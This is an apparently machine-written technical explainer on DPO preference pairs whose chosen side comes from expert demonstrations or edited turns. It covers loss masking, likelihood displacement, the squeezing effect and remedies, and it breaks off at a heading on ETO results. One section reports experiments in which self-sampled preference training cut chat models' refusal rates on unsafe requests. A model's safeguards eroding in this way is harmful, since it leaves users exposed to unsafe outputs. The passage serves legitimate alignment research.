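# Preference pairs whose chosen side comes from expert demonstrations or rewritten turns

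## How a preference pair is built from a conversation

Preference training is a stage of language model development in which the model learns from preference pairs. Each pair contains two responses to the same task, with the better one marked chosen and the worse one marked rejected. Training makes the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one. For a single question and answer, developers often have the model write both responses and a person or another model pick the better one. This is harder for conversations and tasks with many steps, because a model that keeps failing at a long task may never produce an attempt worth choosing. Some developers therefore take the chosen response from a human who did the task, a stronger model, or an editor who repaired the failed reply, and use the model's own failed attempt as the rejected response.

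A shopping task shows what such a pair contains. For *WebShop*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022) built a simulated online shop with 1.18 million products scraped from Amazon, collected 12,087 shopping instructions from crowdworkers, and recorded more than 1,600 human attempts at the task. One instruction is to buy white blackout shades that are easy to install and measure 66 inches wide by 66 inches high. Below are attempts by a human expert and by a model the researchers trained by imitation and then by reinforcement learning.

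| Step | Human expert (chosen) | Model (rejected) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searches for white shades, "66 inches in width and 66 inches in height" | Searches for white blackout shades, "65 inches in width and 66 inches in height" |
| 2 | Opens a CALYX product | Opens a product listed under "Window" |
| 3 | Goes back to the search page | Buys it |
| 4 | Searches for "66 x 66 blackout shades" | |
| 5 | Opens a Milin product | |
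| 6 | Selects the size 66"w x 66"h | |
| 7 | Selects cordless, bottom-up, blackout white | |
| 8 | Buys it | |
| Reward | 1.0 | 0.2 |

The reward is the shop's automatic score. This is the fraction of the requested attributes, options and price limit that the purchase meets, multiplied by a factor that is lower when the product is the wrong type. The human noticed that sellers abbreviate measurements and searched again in the same style. The model got the width wrong by an inch and bought the first product it opened, without selecting a size or colour.

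Yao and colleagues printed the two attempts to compare human and machine shopping, but the attempts also form a preference pair when used as training data. Each attempt is a trajectory, which is a whole task attempt or conversation, with the shopper's actions and the shop's replies in order. A turn is one step on the shopper's side, such as a search or a click; in a conversation, it is a message. The policy is the model being trained, which assigns a probability to every possible next turn given the history so far. The human's trajectory is the chosen side of the pair, and the policy's is the rejected side.

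### The loss and what it counts

A common way to train on such pairs is direct preference optimization (DPO), which *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced as a simple cross-entropy loss that needs no reinforcement learning. The original method compares two single responses. Tajwar, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training a Generally Curious Agent*, use a version for trajectories, which adds up the turns on each side:

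$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \sum_{t} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t^w \mid h_t^w)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t^w \mid h_t^w)} \;-\; \beta \sum_{t} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t^l \mid h_t^l)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t^l \mid h_t^l)}\right)$$

Here $a_t$ is the text of turn $t$ and $h_t$ is everything that came before it. The superscripts $w$ and $l$ mark the chosen ("win") and rejected ("lose") trajectories. The policy is $\pi_\theta$, the reference model is $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training lowers the average of this loss over all the pairs.

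The sums include only tokens (the word fragments a language model reads and writes) on the policy's side of the exchange. In the shades example, they include the search queries and clicks of both the human and the model, but not the shop's results pages. *Trial and Error* (Song, Yin and colleagues, 2024) implements this with a mask that is 1 for tokens in the agent's actions and 0 for tokens in the task description and the environment's replies. The short reasoning its agent writes before each action also counts. The excluded text stays in the history, so the policy still reads the results page before it clicks.

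Masking external replies also follows from the mathematics. Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, wrote out the probability of an entire trajectory, including those replies. The replies have the same probability whichever model is acting, so their probabilities cancel in each ratio. Some earlier work instead computed the loss on the whole transcript as one long response, which amounts to training the model on messages it didn't write.

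The reference model is a frozen copy of the policy, usually taken just before preference training starts. Song and colleagues first train a base agent on expert trajectories, freeze a copy of it as the reference, and take a new copy at the start of each later round. Xiong and colleagues point out that a fixed reference keeps the policy close to its starting point, whereas updating the reference after every round lets the policy move far from that point in small steps.

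The quantity inside $\sigma$ is the margin, which is beta times the difference between the chosen text's change in log-probability and the rejected text's change. Suppose, for example, that the reference model gives the chosen trajectory a log-probability of −40 and the rejected one −12, a likely ordering when the model wrote the rejected one itself. At the start the policy equals the reference, so both changes are zero, the margin is zero and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. The starting gap of 28 doesn't affect the loss. After some training, the chosen trajectory is at −38 and the rejected one at −17. The changes are +2 and −5, so with beta at 0.1 the margin is 0.7 and the loss is about 0.40. A fall of 3 on the chosen side and 10 on the rejected side would give the same margin, so the loss can improve while the probability of the chosen text falls, which is called likelihood displacement.

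Beta determines how much the model must change to reach a low loss. In the objective from which DPO is derived, beta weights the penalty for departing from the reference model. In the DPO loss, a beta of 0.5 would turn the same seven-point difference into a margin of 3.5 and reduce the loss to 0.03, so the pair would have little further effect on training. Song and colleagues used 0.1 for WebShop and 0.5 for ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores.

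### Where the chosen side comes from

Nothing in the formula records who wrote the chosen text. The builder of the dataset decides that, and has several sources to draw on.

A human demonstration can serve as the chosen side of a pair, but it is not always good. Yao and colleagues' expert shoppers fully succeeded on only 59.6% of the test instructions, so whoever builds the pair has to check a human trajectory's reward before marking it as chosen. Song and colleagues compare rewards for every pair and mark the higher-scoring trajectory as chosen, even when it is the agent's own. They drop ties.

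Their expert data also came from mixed sources. For WebShop, they supplemented human trajectories with ones from GPT-4, a stronger model, keeping those with a reward above 0.7. For ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments, the expert actions came from a heuristic search program that ships with the simulation. The program's trajectories contained no reasoning, so GPT-4 wrote a rationale for each step afterwards.

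An edited turn stays closer to the policy, since much of the chosen text can be the model's own wording. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) let a model describe images. They then had GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that reads images, find the sentences that misdescribed the picture and revise them as little as possible.

Finally, the chosen side can come from the policy being trained. Tajwar and colleagues sample many attempts at each task, take the one that succeeds in the fewest turns, and pair it with a randomly picked attempt that failed or took much longer. This method needs no outside author, but the policy must sometimes succeed. It is the natural baseline for pairs whose chosen side comes from outside.

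### How much of the conversation to compare

The shades example compares whole trajectories, which is simple because a final score is enough to rank two attempts. But Ma, Kong and colleagues (2025) object in *SDPO* that this treats every turn in a failed conversation as bad, including the good ones. They add that the second conversation may score better only because the partner was more obliging.

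Their alternative compares segments of dialogue. GPT-4o locates the turn where a failed dialogue went wrong. The policy then replays the conversation five times from just before that turn, and the best replay becomes the candidate for the chosen side. GPT-4o selects the segment of that replay that earned the higher score, and the researchers take a segment with the same number of turns from the failed dialogue. The loss sums over only the turns in these two segments.

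The smallest preference pair covers a single turn. *Agentic-DPO* (Chen and Yuille, 2026) has the policy propose an action at each step of an expert trajectory, then pairs the expert's action with a proposal that differs from it. The loss therefore compares two continuations of the same history.

Ma and colleagues tested pairs built from single turns, whole conversations and segments on SOTOPIA, a benchmark of role-played social situations. GPT-4o rates from 0 to 10 how far a speaker reached a private goal. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model talking to a copy of itself scored 7.81 after imitation training alone, 7.95 with single-turn pairs, 8.29 with whole-conversation pairs and 8.56 with segment pairs. The policy generated both sides of every pair, so the origin of the text does not explain the differences. Where the replays started might explain part of them, since the whole-conversation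 pairs used replays from the opening line and the segment pairs used replays from the point of error. The scores also come from a single test run.

In general, DPO has no exact derivation for pairs of whole trajectories that differ in length. Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents*, attribute this to a normalising constant that cancels in the single-turn case but not when the two sides have different numbers of turns. Xiong and colleagues derive the summed loss exactly for settings where the history fully determines each outside reply, as with a code interpreter, and find it biased when a human or another language model replies.

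### Two meanings of off-policy

Researchers often call chosen text from an outside source "off-policy", a term with two easily confused meanings. In reinforcement learning, as Yang and colleagues note, data is on-policy if it is sampled from the current policy, and it becomes off-policy once the policy changes. For their own analysis, they instead count a response as on-policy if the reference model gives it a probability above some small threshold, regardless of who produced it.

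The definitions of "off-policy" by origin and by probability can give different results. The human shopper and the model both ended by clicking "Buy", so the human's click is off-policy by origin even though the policy assigns it a high probability. Conversely, a policy sampled with a lot of randomness will occasionally write text to which it assigns a very low probability. *P²-DPO* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) adopts the definition by probability but then describes externally revised text as inherently off-policy because it relies on external sources, which follows only under the definition by origin. It is clearer to use "off-policy" for origin and "improbable" for text the policy is unlikely to produce.

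A fixed probability threshold also works poorly for long texts, because total probability shrinks with length. A reply of 200 tokens, each with a probability of one half, has a total probability of about 10⁻⁶⁰, even if the policy wrote it. Perplexity avoids this problem. *Efficient Response Generation Strategy Selection for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025) defines it as the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood per token, and treats it as a simple measure of how familiar a text is to a model. If each token has a probability of one half, the reply has a perplexity of 2 whether it is 200 or 2,000 tokens long.

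Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to reproduce given text, can make a demonstration probable under the model even though the model did not write it. Yang and colleagues fine-tune their model on the revised image descriptions before starting DPO, and use the fine-tuned model as the reference. Song and colleagues, and Chen and Yuille, also begin with SFT on the expert trajectories. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) notes that this step can be advisable whenever the responses in a preference dataset do not come from the model being trained.

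### Two mismatches

Distribution mismatch is the gap between the training data and what the policy itself would write or reach. For conversations, it helps to divide this gap into two parts.

Unfamiliar wording is a mismatch in the text of a turn. The chosen text has a high perplexity because the policy would word it differently, though it may be well able to express the same content. *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language* (2024) tested the effect in ordinary fine-tuning by having GPT-4 write several answers with the same meaning and sorting them by perplexity. A Mistral model trained on the low-perplexity answers scored 30% on an algebra test, against 23% with the high-perplexity ones. The gap was smaller in other comparisons, and the experiment used no preference pairs, so it is stronger evidence that the effect exists than of its size.

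Unvisited situations arise when the policy's history before a turn differs from the expert's. The human's choice of size at step 6 is sound on the Milin page, but a policy that buys at step 3 never gets there. The policy also lands on pages the expert never saw, and its mistakes take it further from the expert's path, which Shi and colleagues describe as compounding error. *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) gives a worst-case rate for a student model trained on a teacher's text. Even if the student's error per step is small on the teacher's histories, the divergence over a whole sequence can grow with the square of its length, so doubling the number of steps can quadruple the divergence. *Regressing the Relative Future* (2024) describes the same problem in dialogue as covariate shift, and removes it by repeatedly collecting new conversations with the current policy. For the same reason,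 *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) has the policy talk to a simulated user during training. It holds that recovery from one's own errors is "fundamentally unlearnable" from fixed logs, which seems too strong for logs that contain recoveries, such as the human's return to the search page at step 3.

A pair can have either mismatch without the other. A rewritten turn follows a history that the policy produced itself, but someone else wrote the turn and may have used wording the policy is unlikely to produce. A scripted click is easy for the policy to generate, but it may be on a page the policy would never open. In a pair of whole trajectories, like the one for the shades, the policy's own situations appear only on the rejected side, with examples of actions to avoid but none of what to do instead.

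## Why training can lower the probability of the chosen response

Likelihood displacement, the fall in the chosen text's probability, can be severe without showing in the loss. Suppose training lowers the log-probability of the chosen text by 5 and that of the rejected text by 25. With beta at 0.1, the margin is 0.1 × (25 − 5) = 2, and the loss drops from 0.69 to 0.13. The pair is almost fully learned as measured by the loss, even though the policy is now $e^5$, or about 148, times less likely to write the chosen text than before training.

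How much a drop in the chosen response's probability matters depends on where the response came from. In *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) argue that the probability should rise, or at least not fall, when a human or a stronger model wrote the chosen response. They note that it is unclear what should happen to the probability of the better response when a model still in training wrote both.

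### What one training step does to each side

Let $g_w$ be the gradient of the chosen text's log-probability, meaning the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters raises it fastest. Let $g_l$ be the same for the rejected text. For whole trajectories, each is a sum over the turns. The loss for one pair is $-\log\sigma(m)$, where $m$ is the margin, and its gradient is

$$\nabla \mathcal{L} = -\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,(g_w - g_l)$$

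The factor $\sigma(-m)$ acts as a weight on the pair. It is one half at the start, when the margin is zero, and shrinks as the margin grows. A gradient descent step with learning rate $\eta$ moves the parameters by $C(g_w - g_l)$, with $C = \eta\beta\sigma(-m)$. To first order, each text's log-probability changes by the inner product of its own gradient with that movement:

$$\Delta \log \pi(w) \approx C\left(\lVert g_w\rVert^2 - \langle g_w, g_l\rangle\right)$$

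$$\Delta \log \pi(l) \approx C\left(\langle g_w, g_l\rangle - \lVert g_l\rVert^2\right)$$

Subtracting the second line from the first gives $C\lVert g_w - g_l\rVert^2$, which is never negative, so the margin grows as intended. But the chosen text loses probability whenever the inner product of the two gradients exceeds the squared norm of the chosen gradient. For example, if the squared norms of the chosen and rejected gradients are 4 and 9 and their inner product is 5, the log-probability of the chosen text falls by $C$ and that of the rejected text falls by $4C$. Yuan and colleagues call this coupling between the gradients gradient entanglement.

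An inner product cannot exceed the product of the two norms, so the chosen response's probability can fall only if the rejected response's gradient has the larger norm. Yuan and colleagues found that it often does. When the chosen response comes from outside the policy, it tends to contain more tokens that the policy finds improbable, and these have larger gradients, measured at the model's output scores, than tokens the policy expects. But gradients also add up over tokens, so a long failed attempt can still have a larger total gradient than a short demonstration.

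In ordinary preference data, the gradients for the chosen and rejected responses usually point in similar directions. *DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) computed their inner product on the test set of UltraFeedback, a dataset in which different models answer the same prompts, and found it was positive for 71.4% of the pairs. In those pairs, training against the rejected response also lowers the probability of the chosen one, though not always by enough to outweigh the increase from training towards it.

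### Where the probability goes

Probabilities sum to one, so when the rejected response loses probability, other responses must gain it. A language model produces a score, or logit, for each option and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function. We can simplify by treating whole responses as three options: the chosen response, the rejected response and everything else. One step of training adds 1 to the chosen response's logit and subtracts 1 from the rejected response's logit.

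| Option | Outside chosen response: before | After | Self-sampled chosen response: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| Failure | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.23 |
| Everything else | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.20 | 0.21 |

The outside response's probability quadruples, but this accounts for only 0.03 of the 0.25 that the failure loses. The other 0.22 goes to responses that were not part of any comparison. The self-sampled response, by contrast, gains nearly all of the probability that the failure loses. Training on an improbable chosen response therefore mainly teaches the policy to avoid one failure, and the result depends on whether the uncompared responses are good attempts or other failures.

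Neither chosen response loses probability here. Each response has its own logit, so raising one and lowering another can only increase the probability of the one that was raised. For a chosen response to lose probability, the responses must share parameters, as they all do in a language model, so that an update to one also changes the others.

Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, reach a similar result for whole datasets. They show that a training step raises a response's probability when its actual win rate against its rivals in the data exceeds the win rate the model implies. At the start of training, the model implies a win rate of one half for every pair, so an expert response that always wins should become more likely. This happened when they trained on a single pair for one step, and the rejected response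 became less likely, as predicted. But after one step on a whole dataset, many chosen responses became less likely. They attribute this to responses with related meanings moving together, an effect their formula leaves out.

They also show that many different policies can minimise the loss. Starting from one such policy, one can multiply the probabilities of all the dataset's responses to a prompt by the same factor, spread the remaining probability over any other responses, and still minimise the loss. The policy may therefore be poor at anything the data do not cover. Kim and colleagues recommend adding better responses to the data, and they show in a simplified model that more frequent high-quality responses strengthen the training signal. This supports using outside demonstrations, provided the policy can learn from them.

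### Similar pairs and the single-token experiments

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) introduced the term "likelihood displacement" in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They call it benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if those responses are much worse.

They trained on one prompt at a time, with a single token as each response, to show that the preferred response's probability can fall without long responses or large datasets. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say whether it agreed. After one epoch of SFT on the preferred tokens, they ran DPO on a randomly chosen prompt and repeated this ten times for each pair of tokens. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over the ten runs.

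| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Probability of the chosen token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes", and "No" with a leading space |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah", "no" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never", other spellings of "sure" |

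When Llama was trained to prefer "Yes" over "No", the displacement was harmless because the probability lost by "Yes" moved to the same word in lower case or with a space in front. When the preferred and rejected tokens had similar meanings, much of the lost probability moved to tokens with the opposite meaning.

The chosen response can lose probability because the model scores every possible next token using the same hidden vector, which condenses the text so far. A token's score is the inner product of this hidden vector and the token's own vector. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the hidden vector in the direction of the "No" vector minus the "Never" vector. Subtracting two such similar vectors removes most of what they share, so the difference may contain little of "No" and may even point towards "Yes". The three-way example had no shared quantity like the hidden vector.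 When Yuan and colleagues analysed a model with frozen hidden vectors, a one-token chosen response always gained probability.

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let $s_w$ be the sum of the hidden vectors the model computes while reading the chosen response, and $s_l$ the same sum for the rejected one. Then

$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle s_w, s_l\rangle - \lVert s_w\rVert^2$$

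This score has the same form as the gradient condition, but it uses hidden vectors instead of gradients and needs only one pass of the model over the data. Razin and colleagues ranked UltraFeedback pairs by the score and trained on sets of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking. Training on higher-scoring sets lowered the probability of the chosen responses more, while training on the lowest-scoring sets raised it. The number of edits separating the two responses did not predict the drop in probability.

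The score also depends on length, because hidden vectors from different responses nearly always have positive inner products. Pairs whose rejected side is longer therefore tend to score higher. In the window-shades example, the human took eight steps and the model took three, which should make the chosen response's probability less likely to fall. A failed agent that takes thirty steps before giving up would make a fall more likely.

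Rewritten turns are a particular concern because an edit may leave most of the text unchanged. Yuan and colleagues trained GPT-2 small, an early language model, to label the sentiment of tweets. When the responses were just "Positive" and "Negative", the probability of the chosen response rose. It fell when both responses ended with the word "sentiment", and fell further when both continued with "based on my judgement". Yuan and colleagues attribute the drop to the identical words that follow the differing word. The gradients for the two copies of these words are nearly the same, so lowering the probability of the rejected copy also lowers that of the chosen copy. The probability of the differing word itself rises in the chosen response. This seems to conflict with the finding that the number of edits predicts little, but UltraFeedback contains few pairs as similar as these artificial ones.

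### Self-sampled pairs are not immune

The refusal experiment by Razin and colleagues found displacement even when the policy had written both responses in every pair, so training on text the policy did not write cannot be the general explanation. They took two chat models that already refused many unsafe requests, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and had each write two responses to every prompt in SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not. If only one response was a refusal, it became the chosen side. Otherwise, a reward model picked the better one.

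Training on these pairs lowered the models' refusal rates when it should have raised them. On the training prompts, the rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama, with similar drops on held-out prompts. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. Training the models to prefer one refusal over another lowered the probability of refusing, much as training a model to prefer "No" over "Never" had raised the probability of "Yes".

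The researchers also trained on SORRY-Bench's own responses, written by a range of other models and labelled by human raters. With these outside pairs, the chosen responses became more probable and the refusal rate did not collapse. This shows that origin alone does not determine whether displacement occurs. The two responses in each outside pair may also have differed more in content, so the result does not show that outside text is safer in general. Pairing an expert's success with the policy's own failure has an advantage here because the two sides usually do different things.

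The most effective remedy in this experiment was discarding data. Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of self-sampled pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, and the refusal rate rose. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but keeping more made the refusal rate decline again.

### The squeezing effect

*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) examines the effect of pushing down the probability of a text that is already unlikely. When training lowers the log-probability of one option in a softmax model, the logits of the other options rise in proportion to their current probabilities. The most likely option therefore gains the most, and less likely ones can lose probability even though training didn't directly lower them. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect.

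Lowering the probability of a rejected response affects other responses differently depending on how likely the rejected one was. Suppose three options have probabilities 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, and a gradient step of size 1 on the logits lowers the log-probability of the last one. The logits change by +0.80, +0.15 and −0.95, and the probabilities become 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. The middle option loses two fifths of its probability even though the step didn't target it. If the step targets the most likely option instead, the probabilities become 0.74, 0.20 and 0.06, so both other options gain.

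In a preference pair, the upward push on the chosen text cancels this side effect as long as both texts have the same history, which is why squeezing did not appear in the earlier three-way example. After the first word that differs, the histories differ too, and the push cancels only part of the side effect.

Ren and Sutherland tested the prediction on models from 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters, using 5,000 pairs from existing datasets in which neither response came from the model being trained. They tracked the chosen and rejected responses, paraphrases of each, and unrelated text. All of these became less likely during DPO. To find where the probability had gone, they also tracked the sequence made up of the model's most likely token at each position of the chosen response. Its log-probability rose from −113 to −63 within eight epochs. Such a sequence need not be a good response,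 or even fluent. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this concentration of probability could explain why models trained with DPO sometimes repeat phrases.

When the rejected side is the policy's own output, training lowers the probability of a likely response rather than an unlikely one. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) gives this as a reason why self-sampled pairs often work better than outside ones. The argument concerns only the rejected side, so it also applies when an expert demonstration is paired with the policy's own failure. The benefit weakens as training makes that failure unlikely. Lowering its probability further then shifts probability toward the policy's most likely output, which can make the chosen response less likely.

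For datasets whose rejected responses come from outside the model, Ren and Sutherland propose running SFT on both responses before DPO, so that the rejected one is no longer improbable. They compared the resulting model with one trained by ordinary SFT and the same DPO. With ChatGPT as the judge, their model won 47% of comparisons before DPO and 69% after four epochs of DPO. With Claude as the judge, it won 47% and 60%. The method teaches the model bad responses first, and *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* warns that DPO may not fully undo the damage if those responses are harmful.

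### Does an improbable chosen response produce any gradient?

Zhang and colleagues, who argue for self-generated pairs, make a stronger claim against outside text. They reason that as the reference model's probability for the chosen response approaches zero, the ratio of policy to reference probability goes to infinity. The margin then also goes to infinity and the weight $\sigma(-m)$ goes to zero, which "effectively nullifies the entire gradient update".

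The reasoning assumes that the policy's probability stays fixed while the reference probability shrinks. In practice, the policy starts as a copy of the reference model, so every pair starts with a weight of one half, even if its chosen text has a log-probability of −60.

The weight falls as the policy learns. Suppose the chosen text's log probability rises from −60 to −40 while the rejected text's stays the same. With beta at 0.1, the margin is 2 and the weight is 0.12, less than a quarter of its initial value. The chosen text is now almost 500 million times more likely, but still improbable. If it is 20 tokens long, its perplexity has fallen from 20 to about 7, whereas the policy's own replies might have a perplexity near 2. With beta at 0.5, the same rise would reduce the weight to about 0.00005.

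So the DPO gradient can shrink to almost nothing before an expert's wording becomes likely. This weakness is different from having no gradient at the start of training, and it is another reason to run SFT on the demonstrations first.

Zhang and colleagues also argue that the penalty for leaving the reference model becomes infinite, making such responses impossible to learn. This is true only when the reference probability is exactly zero, and Kim and colleagues likewise find that an optimal policy stays at zero in that case. A softmax over finite logits never produces an exact zero. If a text has a log-probability of −60 under the reference model, the penalty for moving all probability onto it is 60 times beta, or 6 when beta is 0.1, which a large enough reward can outweigh.

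### Remedies that act on the chosen side

The most direct remedy is an SFT anchor, an extra term that keeps raising the chosen text's probability:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} - \alpha \log \pi_\theta(y_w)$$

Here $y_w$ is the chosen text and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the anchor. With the anchor, the probability of the chosen text falls only if the inner product of the chosen and rejected gradients exceeds $1 + \alpha/(\beta\sigma(-m))$ times the squared norm of the chosen gradient. With $\alpha$ and $\beta$ both at 0.1, that factor is 3 at the start of training and about 9 once the margin $m$ reaches 2. The anchor's relative influence therefore grows as the DPO weight shrinks, which is useful for a demonstration that is still improbable at that point.

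DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, adds a penalty inside the margin instead. Writing $\Delta_w$ and $\Delta_l$ for the changes in log-probability since the reference model, the loss is

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\Delta_w - \Delta_l - \lambda\max(0, -\Delta_w)\right]\right)$$

In the example with falls of 5 and 25, setting $\lambda$ to 5 changes the margin from 2 to −0.5 and raises the loss from 0.13 to 0.97, which is higher than before training. The penalty is zero once the chosen text returns to its reference probability, so it prevents a decline but, unlike the anchor, does not help raise an improbable demonstration above that level.

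Yuan and colleagues trained 7- and 8-billion-parameter models on pairs of summaries. Losses with an explicit term for the chosen text consistently raised its probability, while plain DPO tended to lower it. In the refusal experiment, adding an SFT term prevented the collapse, but Razin and colleagues got higher refusal rates by filtering the data.

A higher probability for the chosen text does not guarantee better responses. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on UltraFeedback. The model's length-adjusted win rate against a strong baseline, as scored by a model judge, was 3.7% before preference training and 9.4% after plain DPO, but only 4.3% with an SFT anchor and 4.5% with DPO-Positive. The comparison may favor plain DPO, because that model was a released checkpoint from another project,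 while Pang and colleagues trained the anchored models themselves. The data also consisted of model-written answers of mixed quality, and there is more reason to keep the probability of a verified expert solution high than that of the better of two ordinary answers.

Pang and colleagues reached 14.4% by using DPO for pairs with clearly different quality ratings and SFT on the chosen response for pairs with nearly equal ratings. Anchored preference optimization, introduced together with a method for editing failed responses, instead specifies whether each side's probability should rise or fall.

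### Remedies that act on the rejected side

Another approach is to weaken the push against the failure. *DPO-Shift* multiplies the rejected term by a factor $f$ between 0 and 1:

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\Delta_w - f\beta\Delta_l\right)$$

The probability of the chosen text then falls only if the inner product exceeds the chosen text's squared gradient norm divided by $f$. Using $f$ also weakens the separation between the two sides, so Yang, Jiang and colleagues advise keeping it close to 1. Their 7- and 8-billion-parameter models outperformed those trained with DPO on MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn questions with answers graded by a model.

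A fixed factor weakens the push against every failure, including those the policy still often produces. Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, use a factor that depends on how likely the rejected text currently is:

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\Delta_w - g\,\Delta_l\right]\right), \qquad g = \sigma\left(50\,(s - 0.10)\right)$$

Here $s$ is the geometric mean of the rejected text's token probabilities, which is 1 divided by its perplexity. The gate $g$ is close to 1 while the policy gives the rejected tokens high probability, 0.5 when the text's perplexity reaches 10, and below 0.01 when the text has become very unlikely. Training therefore pushes down the probability of a failure sampled from the policy strongly at first, then eases off before squeezing becomes severe.

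They compared several remedies on Pythia-410M, a small language model, using 5,000 pairs of assistant responses. The table shows changes in log-probability relative to the model before preference training. IPO and Cal-DPO are variants of DPO that aim for a fixed target instead of an ever-larger margin.

| Method | Chosen | Rejected | Unrelated responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −11.9 | −26.4 | −27.6 |
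| SFT on both sides, then DPO | −12.2 | −23.3 | −20.3 |
| DPO-Shift | −10.6 | −25.4 | −25.1 |
| IPO | −1.0 | −9.4 | −7.8 |
| Cal-DPO | +1.0 | −6.7 | −3.0 |
| Gated DPO | +1.2 | −7.3 | −1.4 |

SFT on both sides reduced the damage to unrelated responses but did not help the chosen ones, so the better win rates that Ren and Sutherland found must come from something other than a more probable chosen response. Displacement also varied greatly between models. On the same data, plain DPO lowered the chosen responses of a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model by only 0.06. The gate raised the chosen responses in all eight combinations of model and dataset that Mouiche and Bahi tried. Their evidence that responses improved is much weaker, since model judges preferred the gated versions in 52% to 69% of comparisons, on just 30 prompts.

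### Changing the penalty

Two methods from 2026 alter what the loss asks for. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, trace displacement to the penalty for leaving the reference model. For each response, let $t$ be its probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model. The penalty is built from a function $f(t)$, and the loss becomes

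$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta f'(t_w) - \beta f'(t_l)\right)$$

The penalty in ordinary DPO uses $f(t) = t\log t$, which is lowest at $t = 1/e$, about 0.37. Pipano and colleagues prove that the DPO loss is the same whether the penalty covers all possible responses or only those in the dataset. If it covers only those in the dataset, and some response outside the dataset is at least as good, the optimal policy gives every response in the dataset at most 37% of its original probability. To avoid this, they require a function whose lowest point is at $t = 1$ or above.

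Their choice, SquaredPO, uses $f(t) = (\log t)^2/2$, so $f'(t) = (\log t)/t$. Dividing by $t$ makes any fall in probability count for more. With beta at 0.1 and the chosen text's probability unchanged, a margin of 2 requires the rejected text's log probability to fall by only 2.2, compared with 20 under DPO. Pipano and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on pairs of summaries and report competitive performance and less displacement than with DPO.

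However, the formula looks poorly suited to improbable demonstrations. $(\log t)/t$ peaks when $t$ is about 2.7 and then declines, so the loss stops rewarding increases in the chosen text's probability after it has risen by one log unit. A demonstration that needs to rise by 20 log units would get no help after the first.

*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) instead adds a term that conserves the total probability of the pair. In the three-way example, the combined probability of the expert's response and the failure fell from 0.61 to 0.39. If that total were conserved, the probability lost by the failure would go to the expert's response instead of to everything else. This is the desired result when the expert's solution is verified, provided the policy can learn the solution's content and not only its wording.

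## Expert trajectories paired with the agent's own failures

In 2024, Song and colleagues described the basic method for building these pairs, exploration-based trajectory optimization (ETO). ETO trains an agent to imitate an expert, has the agent attempt the same tasks, and then trains it to prefer the expert's trajectories to its own failures. Later methods often use ETO as a baseline. Its original scores are outdated because most come from Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small model released in 2023, but the experiments are still useful for identifying which parts of the method matter.

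### The training loop

1. Fine-tune the model on expert trajectories for three epochs (passes through the data).
2. Have the resulting agent attempt every training task once.
3. Compare the final reward of each attempt with that of the expert trajectory for the same task. Mark the higher-scoring one as chosen and drop ties.
4. Train the agent on these pairs with DPO for three epochs, then return to step 2 with the new agent.

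WebShop has 1,938 training tasks, ScienceWorld has 1,483 and ALFWorld has 3,321. Each round yields at most one pair per task, and a task's expert trajectory stays the same in every round.

WebShop's expert trajectories came from humans and GPT-4, and ScienceWorld's came from a search program. Song and colleagues describe ALFWorld's as human-annotated examples that come with the environment. ETO's results therefore only partly reflect the use of human demonstrations.

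In WebShop, the agent's own trajectory can become the chosen one because the cutoff for GPT-4 trajectories allowed imperfect purchases. This can't happen in ALFWorld if the expert succeeded, because the reward there is either 0 or 1. Comparing rewards is a sensible safeguard, since strong models often fail at these tasks. *Exploring Expert Failures Improves LLM Agent Tuning* (2025) lists 11,338 GPT-4 trajectories for WebShop, of which only 4,106 count as positive.

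### Results with Llama 2
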